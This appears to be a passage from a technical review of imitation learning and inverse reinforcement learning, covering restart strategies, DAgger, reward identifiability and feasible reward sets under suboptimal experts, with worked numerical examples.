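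Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that errors do not compound quadratically, because the misspecification term is linear in the horizon. This holds only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ does not grow with the horizon. Suppose the expert earns 1 per step, while every policy in the learner's class slips with probability 0.001 at each step and earns nothing after a slip. Over 100 steps, $\epsilon_\Pi$ is 0.049 and the gap is 4.9. Over 200 steps, $\epsilon_\Pi$ nearly doubles and the gap nearly quadruples, to 18.8. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake, and that on a cliff none can.

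### Where to restart the learner

The expert's states can be a poor place to practise. A humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend restarting from states that the best policy in the class would visit. That policy is unknown, but other data may cover its states, such as imperfect demonstrations by a robot with the same body. In their analysis, the value of such data depends on the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the data. If the best policy passes through a doorway on half of its trips, but only 5% of the trips in the data do, the ratio is at least 10, and the corresponding error bound grows tenfold.

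(Their finite-sample proof contains a slip. It treats the average over the pooled states as the sum of the averages over the two sources, without their weights. The exact condition it gives for when extra data help is therefore not established, though the argument about coverage does not depend on that step.)

They tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot in a small maze. The expert reached the goal through the upper corridor. In the learner's maze, a block closed that corridor's entrance, so the learner had to take the lower one, which reduced the maximum reward from 1.0 to 0.9. The learner had 100,000 state-action pairs from the expert and 100,000 from a policy trained in the blocked maze. Two baselines used behavioural cloning, one on the expert's data and one on both data sets. Two others, MM and FILTER, used inverse reinforcement learning and differed from GUITAR only in where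 the learner started practising. MM always started at the maze entrance, FILTER started from the expert's states, and GUITAR started from states in the second data set.

GUITAR was the only one of the three interactive methods to solve the maze over ten random seeds and about 1.25 million steps. FILTER sometimes restarted the learner at places in the upper corridor, beyond the block, that it will never reach from the entrance. The learner can practise the last stretch to the goal from there, but it learns nothing about the lower corridor by doing so.

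A milder test stopped every episode after 50 steps, so the learner could not reach the second half of the maze. GUITAR again learned faster than FILTER over five seeds. In a third test, the learner's body differed from the expert's. The humanoid's right thigh was 50% larger and its right foot 33% larger. The four-legged robot's leg segments were 38% larger, and some joints had different ranges. FILTER could not run because the expert's poses do not fit the new body. GUITAR learned faster than MM over five seeds, and the clones did badly.

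These results support the advice on restarts, but the second data set was very generous, as it came from the best policy the learner could execute. Cloning that data set alone would have been a well-specified problem and might have solved the maze, but the baselines did not include it. A separate test used a poorer second data set, from an expert who had the same body as the learner and took random actions 5% or 25% of the time. The learner could not jump to arbitrary states in this test, so it first followed a cloned policy to a starting point. The benefit depended on how good the cloned policy was, and there was no benefit on the humanoid.

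The restart states also did not need to cover all of the best policy's states. In a larger maze, restarting from only the short demonstrations (under 500 steps) worked as well as restarting from all of them, but restarting from only the long ones failed.

### Asking the expert on the learner's own states

A much older way to use the environment is to let the learner act and ask the expert what it would have done. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the best-known version, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The expert acts first, and the learner trains to imitate the recorded actions. Then, in each of several rounds, the learner acts, the expert labels every state the learner visited with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data so far.

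If a clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, its extra cost can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. DAgger's bound is

$$uT\epsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single policy in the class achieves on all the states visited during training, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With $T=100$, an error of 1% and $u=2$, the leading terms are 100 for cloning and 2 for DAgger. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) singles out the case where the class lacks the expert and the expert never visits some states. There, quadratic growth is unavoidable without repeated access to the expert.

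Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train a linear controller that steered from image features in a racing game. More laps by the human expert did not improve the clone, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planner with access to the game's internal state, which the learner lacked. The clone got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before them. The policy trained with DAgger learned to get free and travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

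Querying the expert is not always worth the effort. According to *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), cloning cannot be improved on in general if the expert's effort is measured per trajectory, but querying provably does better if effort is measured per labelled state and mistakes are easy to recover from. Newer variants try to use fewer labels. *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help only in states that look novel or risky, and HG-DAgger, in which the human decides when to take over.

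None of this removes $\epsilon_N$, the part of the error that comes from the policy class. Li and Zhang (2023) point out in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* that this term also depends on which states the learner visits during training, so nobody can bound it in advance without further assumptions. In their experiments with networks too small to represent the expert, a version of DAgger that trains several policies on resampled data beat DAgger and cloning, mainly because it collected more useful states.

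They also show that querying the expert can lead the learner to make the more costly mistake. In their example, an expert skier takes a fast slope at no cost. The learner has two policies. One takes an easy slope, for a total cost of 1. The other follows the expert onto the fast slope, fails at the next turn and incurs a total cost of $T-1$. The policies differ only in the first choice, where the second agrees with the expert, so the second has the lower imitation loss whatever states the learner visits. A learner trained by any method whose average regret vanishes therefore ends up taking the fast slope almost every time, at a cost of 99 instead of 1 when $T=100$.

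Weighting each disagreement by its cost does not help, because the expert's values are calculated as if the expert will ski the rest of the way. GUITAR's backward search evaluates the first choice by what the learner will do next, so with the true cost as its reward it would pick the easy slope. GUITAR's guarantee does not reflect this advantage, because the failed turn makes $T\epsilon_\Pi$ equal to $T-1$ as well.

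Labels are also of limited use when the expert acts on information that the learner cannot observe. Suppose the swerve expert knows which side of the obstacle is clear and goes that way, but the learner sees only the obstacle. However many labels the learner collects, half are left and half are right. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that such a learner averages over the hidden information, so here it swerves at random and picks the blocked side half the time. Slowing down to look might carry only a small penalty, but the expert never needs to look, so this action never appears in the labels. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) adds a prior belief about how heavily such exploration is penalised, while the 2020 paper's method, ADVISOR, shifts weight between imitation and a reward signal.

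## What the recovered reward means

A learner that will only drive on the road where it trained can discard the fitted reward once it has a policy. The reward matters to someone who wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve, or who needs a policy for a different road. When no reward in the class makes the expert optimal, the learner still returns a parameter, which converges to the best-fitting parameter $\theta^*$ as the amount of data grows. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define $\theta^*$ only as the minimiser of the population risk, so it need not describe the expert's motives.

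### A fit to the expert and the road together

Take again the driver who goes right on 80% of trips, left on 20% and never straight, with rewards $\theta a$ and $\beta=1$. The best-fitting parameter makes the soft-optimal policy's average action equal to the driver's, which is 0.6. If the road has $m$ straight lanes, $\theta^*$ solves

$$\frac{e^{\theta}-e^{-\theta}}{e^{\theta}+m+e^{-\theta}}=0.6.$$

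With one straight lane, $\theta^*\approx1.06$. If roadworks close that lane, the driver drives exactly as before, having never used it. But $\theta^*$ falls to $\ln2\approx0.69$, and the reward class now fits perfectly.

The estimate changes because a soft-optimal driver would use the straight lane. At $\theta=1.06$ such a driver takes it on 24% of trips, which moves the average action towards zero, so $\theta$ has to be larger to keep the average at 0.6. If the learner uses $\theta=1.06$ on the road without the lane, it predicts that the driver will go right on 89% of trips instead of 80%. The error grows with the number of lanes the driver ignores.

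| Straight lanes, all unused | Fitted θ | Predicted share of right swerves once they close |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 89% |
| 3 | 1.66 | 97% |
| 10 | 2.73 | 99.6% |

The driver behaves identically in all four rows. Conversely, different drivers can have the same $\theta^*$. Someone who goes straight on 40% of trips and right on 60% also averages 0.6, so $\theta^*$ is again 1.06. If the lane closes and this driver still never goes left, they swerve right on 100% of trips. The learner incorrectly predicts 89% for both drivers.

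A driver who is soft-optimal for $\theta=1.06$ would respond to the closure as predicted, and estimates from the two roads would agree up to sampling error. Comparing estimates across environments therefore tests the model. With 400 trips on each road, the two estimates for the 80% driver would differ by about three standard errors. In this small example it is quicker to inspect the log, because the model predicts straight runs on a quarter of trips and the log has none, but few real policies are so easy to inspect.

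### What demonstrations can identify

Even unlimited data from a soft-optimal expert does not fully determine the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, ignoring state-action pairs that no soft-optimal policy reaches, two bounded rewards give the same soft-optimal distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ by a potential-shaping term.

For rewards that are linear in features, the curvature matrix $H(\theta)$ of the risk gives a practical criterion. Adding a vector $\xi$ to the parameter leaves the trajectory law unchanged exactly when $H(\theta)\,\xi=0$, which means that $\xi$ is in the kernel of $H(\theta)$. The reason is the identity

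$$\xi^{\top}H(\theta)\,\xi=\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E^{\pi_\theta}\big[A_{t,\xi}(s_t,a_t)^2\big],$$

where $A_{t,\xi}$ is the advantage of an action under the reward $r_\xi$ alone, with no entropy bonus. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is, so $\xi$ is in the kernel only if $r_\xi$ never makes one reachable action better than another. Since the flat directions are the same at every $\theta$, the learner can compute the kernel at $\theta=0$, where the soft-optimal policy is uniform, before it has seen a single demonstration.

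The driver who avoids a ditch shows why the kernel matters. Let the only actions be left and right, and let the reward have two features, one for swerving left and one for landing in the ditch. If the ditch is on the left, the two features always have the same value. The curvature at $\theta=0$ and $\beta=1$ is

$$H(0)=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and its kernel consists of the multiples of $(1,-1)$. A driver who goes left on 27% of trips may have a weight of $-1$ on swerving left or a weight of $-1$ on the ditch, and no log from this road can separate the two. On a road with the ditch on the right, a driver who dislikes swerving left still goes left 27% of the time, whereas one who dislikes the ditch does so 73% of the time.

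On that other road the off-diagonal entries of the matrix are negative, and the kernel consists of the multiples of $(1,1)$. The two kernels share only the zero vector, so demonstrations from both roads identify both weights. Demonstrations from a single road leave one direction of the weights undetermined, however many there are, because which terms count as potential shaping depends on the transition law. A change of reward that doesn't affect the driver's behaviour on one road can reverse it on another.

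### Harmless and harmful errors about the expert

The learner also has to assume how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Some errors in this assumption are harmless. A wrong entropy weight, for example, only multiplies the fitted reward by a positive number, which does not change which policies are hard-optimal in any environment. The rescaled reward, combined with the learner's $\beta$, also predicts the expert's choices correctly in every environment. This argument assumes that the reward class contains the rescaled reward and that the expert is equally random everywhere. A driver who is more careful in narrow streets than on wide ones has no single entropy weight.

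Misjudging how far ahead the expert plans is harmful. The short-sighted driver chooses between lanes $x$ and $y$ by coin toss and then, in lane $y$, usually takes the smooth line, which is worth 2. A learner that assumes foresight calculates a soft value of $\log(1+e^2)\approx2.13$ for lane $y$ and only $\log2\approx0.69$ for lane $x$. The coin toss then makes sense only if entering lane $y$ carries a penalty. If the reward class has a feature for the choice of lane, the learner infers a penalty of 1.43 for entering lane $y$ and fits the driver's behaviour exactly.

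If the smooth line is closed in both lanes, the lanes become identical. The driver still tosses a coin, but the learned reward predicts lane $y$ on only 19% of trips. Checking the fit on the original road could not have revealed this mistake, because the misspecification floor there was zero. The same can happen with any Markov expert that uses every action, because the reward $\beta\log\pi^{\mathrm E}$ always fits. In a rich reward class, a wrong assumption about planning can therefore distort the learned reward without raising the floor.

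### A best expert and weaker ones

A learner can avoid modelling an expert's mistakes by assuming only a limit on their size. In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues assume that one expert is hard-optimal and that the learner also observes weaker experts. For example, a racing team can observe its test drivers as well as its professionals. For each weaker expert $i$, the learner knows a number $\xi_i$ that bounds that expert's shortfall from every starting state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, with a discount factor $\gamma$. The learner describes the feasible set, which contains every reward that satisfies all these conditions, rather than choosing one reward.

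Their main theorem gives the exact shape of this set. Up to potential shaping, a reward is determined by numbers $\zeta(s,a)\ge0$, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one. For actions that the best expert takes, $\zeta$ is zero. Each weaker expert adds the condition

$$\sum_s d^{\,i}_{s'}(s)\sum_a\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\zeta(s,a)\le\xi_i\qquad\text{for every starting state }s',$$

where $d^{\,i}_{s'}(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$. A weaker expert therefore provides information only about actions that it takes and the best expert does not. Suppose there is one decision, the professional goes right and the amateur goes left. The professional's choice implies that right is worth at least as much as left, which leaves half of the unit square of possible reward pairs. With $\xi=0.5$, the amateur reduces this area from 0.5 to 0.375, and with $\xi=0.1$ to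 0.095.

Poiani and colleagues give recipes for finding $\xi_i$ without knowing the reward. If the weaker expert is optimal for the same reward but with discount factor $\gamma'$, then

$$\xi_i=\frac{2\,|\gamma-\gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}$$

is enough. For 0.9 and 0.89 this is 1.8, compared with a largest possible shortfall of 10. For 0.9 and 0.8 it is already 10, so the weaker expert adds nothing.

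Another recipe covers an expert whose action probabilities in each state differ from the best expert's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. It sets $\xi_i=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is too small. Suppose staying on the road earns 1 per step and leaving it earns nothing from then on, with $\gamma=0.9$. The best expert earns 10. An expert who leaves with probability 0.05 at each step has $\varepsilon=0.1$ and earns about 6.6, a shortfall of 3.4, but the recipe allows only 1, so the learner would exclude the true reward. Setting $\xi_i=\varepsilon/\big(2(1-\gamma)^2\big)$, which is 5 here, fixes this.

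The work is theoretical apart from some simple numerical experiments. In an earlier version, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) count the samples needed to estimate the feasible set. The learner may query any state and action, and receives a next state and one action from each expert. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, accuracy $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, every method needs on the order of

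$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

queries on some problem. For 100 states, 5 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, that is about 500 million, up to a constant. Weaker experts can raise the requirement further if they take their informative actions only rarely. Querying all state-action pairs equally often matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, when the shortfalls are small.

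False assumptions do not make this feasible set empty, because a constant reward gives every expert a shortfall of zero and therefore satisfies any set of upper bounds. Instead, they leave the wrong rewards in the set. If an expert assumed to be optimal takes every action at least occasionally, only trivial rewards remain, as with the driver who goes straight once in a thousand trips. If the true difference between right and left is 0.7 and the designer declares $\xi=0.5$, the learner discards the true reward and keeps a plausible-looking set of others.

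Poiani and colleagues also cover lower bounds, for experts known to fall short by at least $\xi_i$. Positive lower bounds exclude constant rewards, but they can also exclude every other reward. This happens whenever the weaker expert and the best one behave identically from some starting state onwards, because their values there are equal under every reward.

### Declared shortfalls without an optimal expert

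Often nobody in the data is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a declared upper bound $\varepsilon_k$ on each demonstrator's shortfall under the true reward. They scale discounted occupancy measures to sum to 1, and consider non-negative rewards that sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. A reward $r$ is feasible if some function $v$ satisfies

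$$\begin{aligned}
v(s)&\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')\mid s,a]&&\text{for all }s,a,\\
(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[v(s_1)]-\langle r,\mu^k\rangle&\le\varepsilon_k&&\text{for every demonstrator }k.
\end{aligned}$$

The condition on all states and actions makes $v$ at least as large as the best attainable value. The condition on demonstrator $k$ then limits that demonstrator's shortfall to $\varepsilon_k$. The problem is linear in $r$ and $v$, so a standard linear-programming solver can solve it.

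The theory assumes that the declared bounds are true for every reward the learner hopes to recover. Adding a demonstrator can then only shrink the feasible set, and it never removes one of those rewards. Let $\mu^*$ be the occupancy measure of the truly optimal policy, which the learner never sees. For every feasible reward, the shortfall of $\mu^*$ is at most

$$\|\mu^k-\mu^*\|_1+\varepsilon_k,$$

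because moving from $\mu^k$ to $\mu^*$ changes the return by at most the distance between them. The same bound holds for mixtures of demonstrators, but it is small only if some demonstrator or mixture is close to optimal.

Another theorem is meant for demonstrators who all perform poorly but make different mistakes. It assumes that for every reward $\tilde r$ under which $\mu^*$ falls short of optimal by more than $\delta$, there is a demonstrator $k$ who meets two conditions. The demonstrator's shortfall nearly reaches the allowance $\varepsilon_k$ under some reward $r'$ that makes $\mu^*$ optimal, and $\mu^*$ beats the demonstrator by more under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$. The demonstrator's shortfall under $\tilde r$ then exceeds $\varepsilon_k$, so $\tilde r$ is infeasible. Under every feasible reward, therefore, $\mu^*$ falls short by at most $\delta$.

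This condition is hard to meet. If $\tilde r$ rewards only one action, and the optimal policy never takes it, then $\mu^*$ gets zero reward and cannot outperform any policy. The theorem can therefore apply only when $\delta$ is at least the highest frequency with which any policy could take such an action. For a single decision in a single state, that frequency is 1, which is also the largest possible shortfall, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The linear constraints may still exclude such rewards, so the method can do better than its guarantee.

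Demonstrations can also fail to distinguish a reward from its reverse. Suppose each trip has one of two obstacles, equally often, and swerving left is correct for both. Driver A swerves left at the first obstacle and right at the second, and driver B does the opposite. If the true reward is $\tfrac12$ for a left swerve at either obstacle, both drivers fall short of the optimum by $\tfrac14$. They fall short by the same amount under the reversed reward, which favours swerving right. Both rewards are therefore feasible, and more trips by A and B won't distinguish them.

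Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which shorten the way to a fixed goal. In one test, each demonstrator knew a single portal and ignored the others. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. Under a maximum-entropy baseline fitted to the pooled data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. All the demonstrators had the same goal, which probably breaks the kind of symmetry that makes the learner fail with drivers A and B. In another test, each successive demonstrator knew more portals, and the last demonstrator was optimal. The shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002, while the baseline's fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

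These scores need careful interpretation because a constant reward would get a perfect zero. Kim and colleagues avoid choosing a constant reward by selecting the reward in the feasible set that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a poor baseline policy. Their language-model experiment uses a more demanding score. Five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools and called the others incorrectly. With one demonstrator, the learned model preferred the correct answer to one with a single error in 64% of comparisons, rising to 75% with five demonstrators. A constant reward would score 50%, and the maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32%.

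The designer may not know $\varepsilon_k$. Kim and colleagues suggest treating it as a tuning parameter, starting high and lowering it while checking validation results. In the grid tests they set it to 0.1 for every expert, and they did not report what happens when the declared values are wrong. A constant reward is always feasible here too, so values that are too low again distort the feasible set without emptying it.

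Suppose the driver goes left, straight and right with probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and the true reward is $\tfrac12$ for either swerve and 0 for hitting the obstacle. The true shortfall is 0.05. If the designer declares 0.01 instead, every remaining reward values a swerve at most 0.1 above hitting the obstacle, because the driver goes straight one time in ten. The true difference is 0.5. If the designer declares zero, only the constant reward remains.

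The designer can exclude constant rewards by adding comparisons, such as "driver A earns at least 0.2 more than driver B". But if the designer has also declared that B falls short of the optimum by at most 0.1, no reward satisfies both claims, and the feasible set is empty. An empty set shows that some claim is false, though not which one. If false upper bounds shrink the set without emptying it, the designer can't tell from the set that anything is wrong.

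### One expert in several environments

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the entropy model and gets extra information from additional environments. It assumes that one expert is soft-optimal for the same reward in every environment on a list. To choose where the expert drives next, the learner adds up the curvature matrices of the environments visited so far and picks the environment on the list whose curvature is largest relative to that sum. In the ditch example, trips on the road with the ditch on the left provide no curvature along $(1,-1)$. All the curvature of the other road lies in that direction, so the learner picks that road next.

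After $n$ rounds of $m$ trips each, the guaranteed shortfall in a new environment $P$ has two parts. Up to logarithmic factors, and after the warm-up phase, they are of order

$$\frac{d_*\,d_U}{nm}\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2.$$

Here $d_*$ is a version of the effective dimension, $d_U$ is the number of parameter directions that the listed environments together identify, and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly behaviour in $P$ depends on the remaining directions. More demonstrations shrink the term containing $nm$, but only a better list of environments reduces the other term. For example, if every listed road has its ditch on the left, the learner can remain wrong about a road with its ditch on the right however long it trains.

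The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, and the test measured the largest shortfall over 1,000 new environments. In evenly diverse lists, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts. In unevenly diverse lists, some environments resembled each other and others were unlike the rest.

| Learner | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
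|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Cycling through the list | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Policy cloned in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, even though every expert in these tests was soft-optimal for a reward in the class. Inferring a reward was an advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments. In the random mazes, the active learner often picked mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. These were still useful because the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally good.

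An appendix allows the expert to be soft-optimal for a parameter $\tilde\theta$ that differs slightly from the true $\theta^{\mathrm E}$, as long as $\tilde\theta$ is the same in every environment. The resulting error is proportional to the expert's shortfall, and more data do not remove it. For a wrong entropy weight the shortfall is small, because it grows with the square of the error in the weight. If the true swerve reward is $a$ and the driver behaves as if it were $0.8\,a$, the shortfall at $\beta=1$ is only 0.009.

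The two parameters must be very close, however. With $B_\phi$ now bounding the features of a single step, the proof requires

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^{\mathrm E}\|\le\frac{\beta}{B_\phi\,T(T+1)}$$

along the identifiable directions. With the experiments' own settings, $T=100$, $\beta=0.05$ and $B_\phi=1$, the right side is about 0.000005.

The driver who goes right on 80% of trips violates even the relaxed assumption, since no single $\theta$ fits this driver's choices both with and without the straight lane. The learner still returns an estimate, because the combined risk always has a minimiser in the bounded parameter set. If half the trips come from each road, the estimate is $\theta\approx0.85$, which predicts right swerves on 85% of trips once the lane is closed. If nine trips in ten come from the road with the lane open, the estimate is 1.01. It therefore depends on the mix of roads,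 which an active learner chooses itself. A designer who suspects such a driver can fit each road separately before combining them. A gap like the one between 1.06 and 0.69 then shows that the roads do not share a reward.
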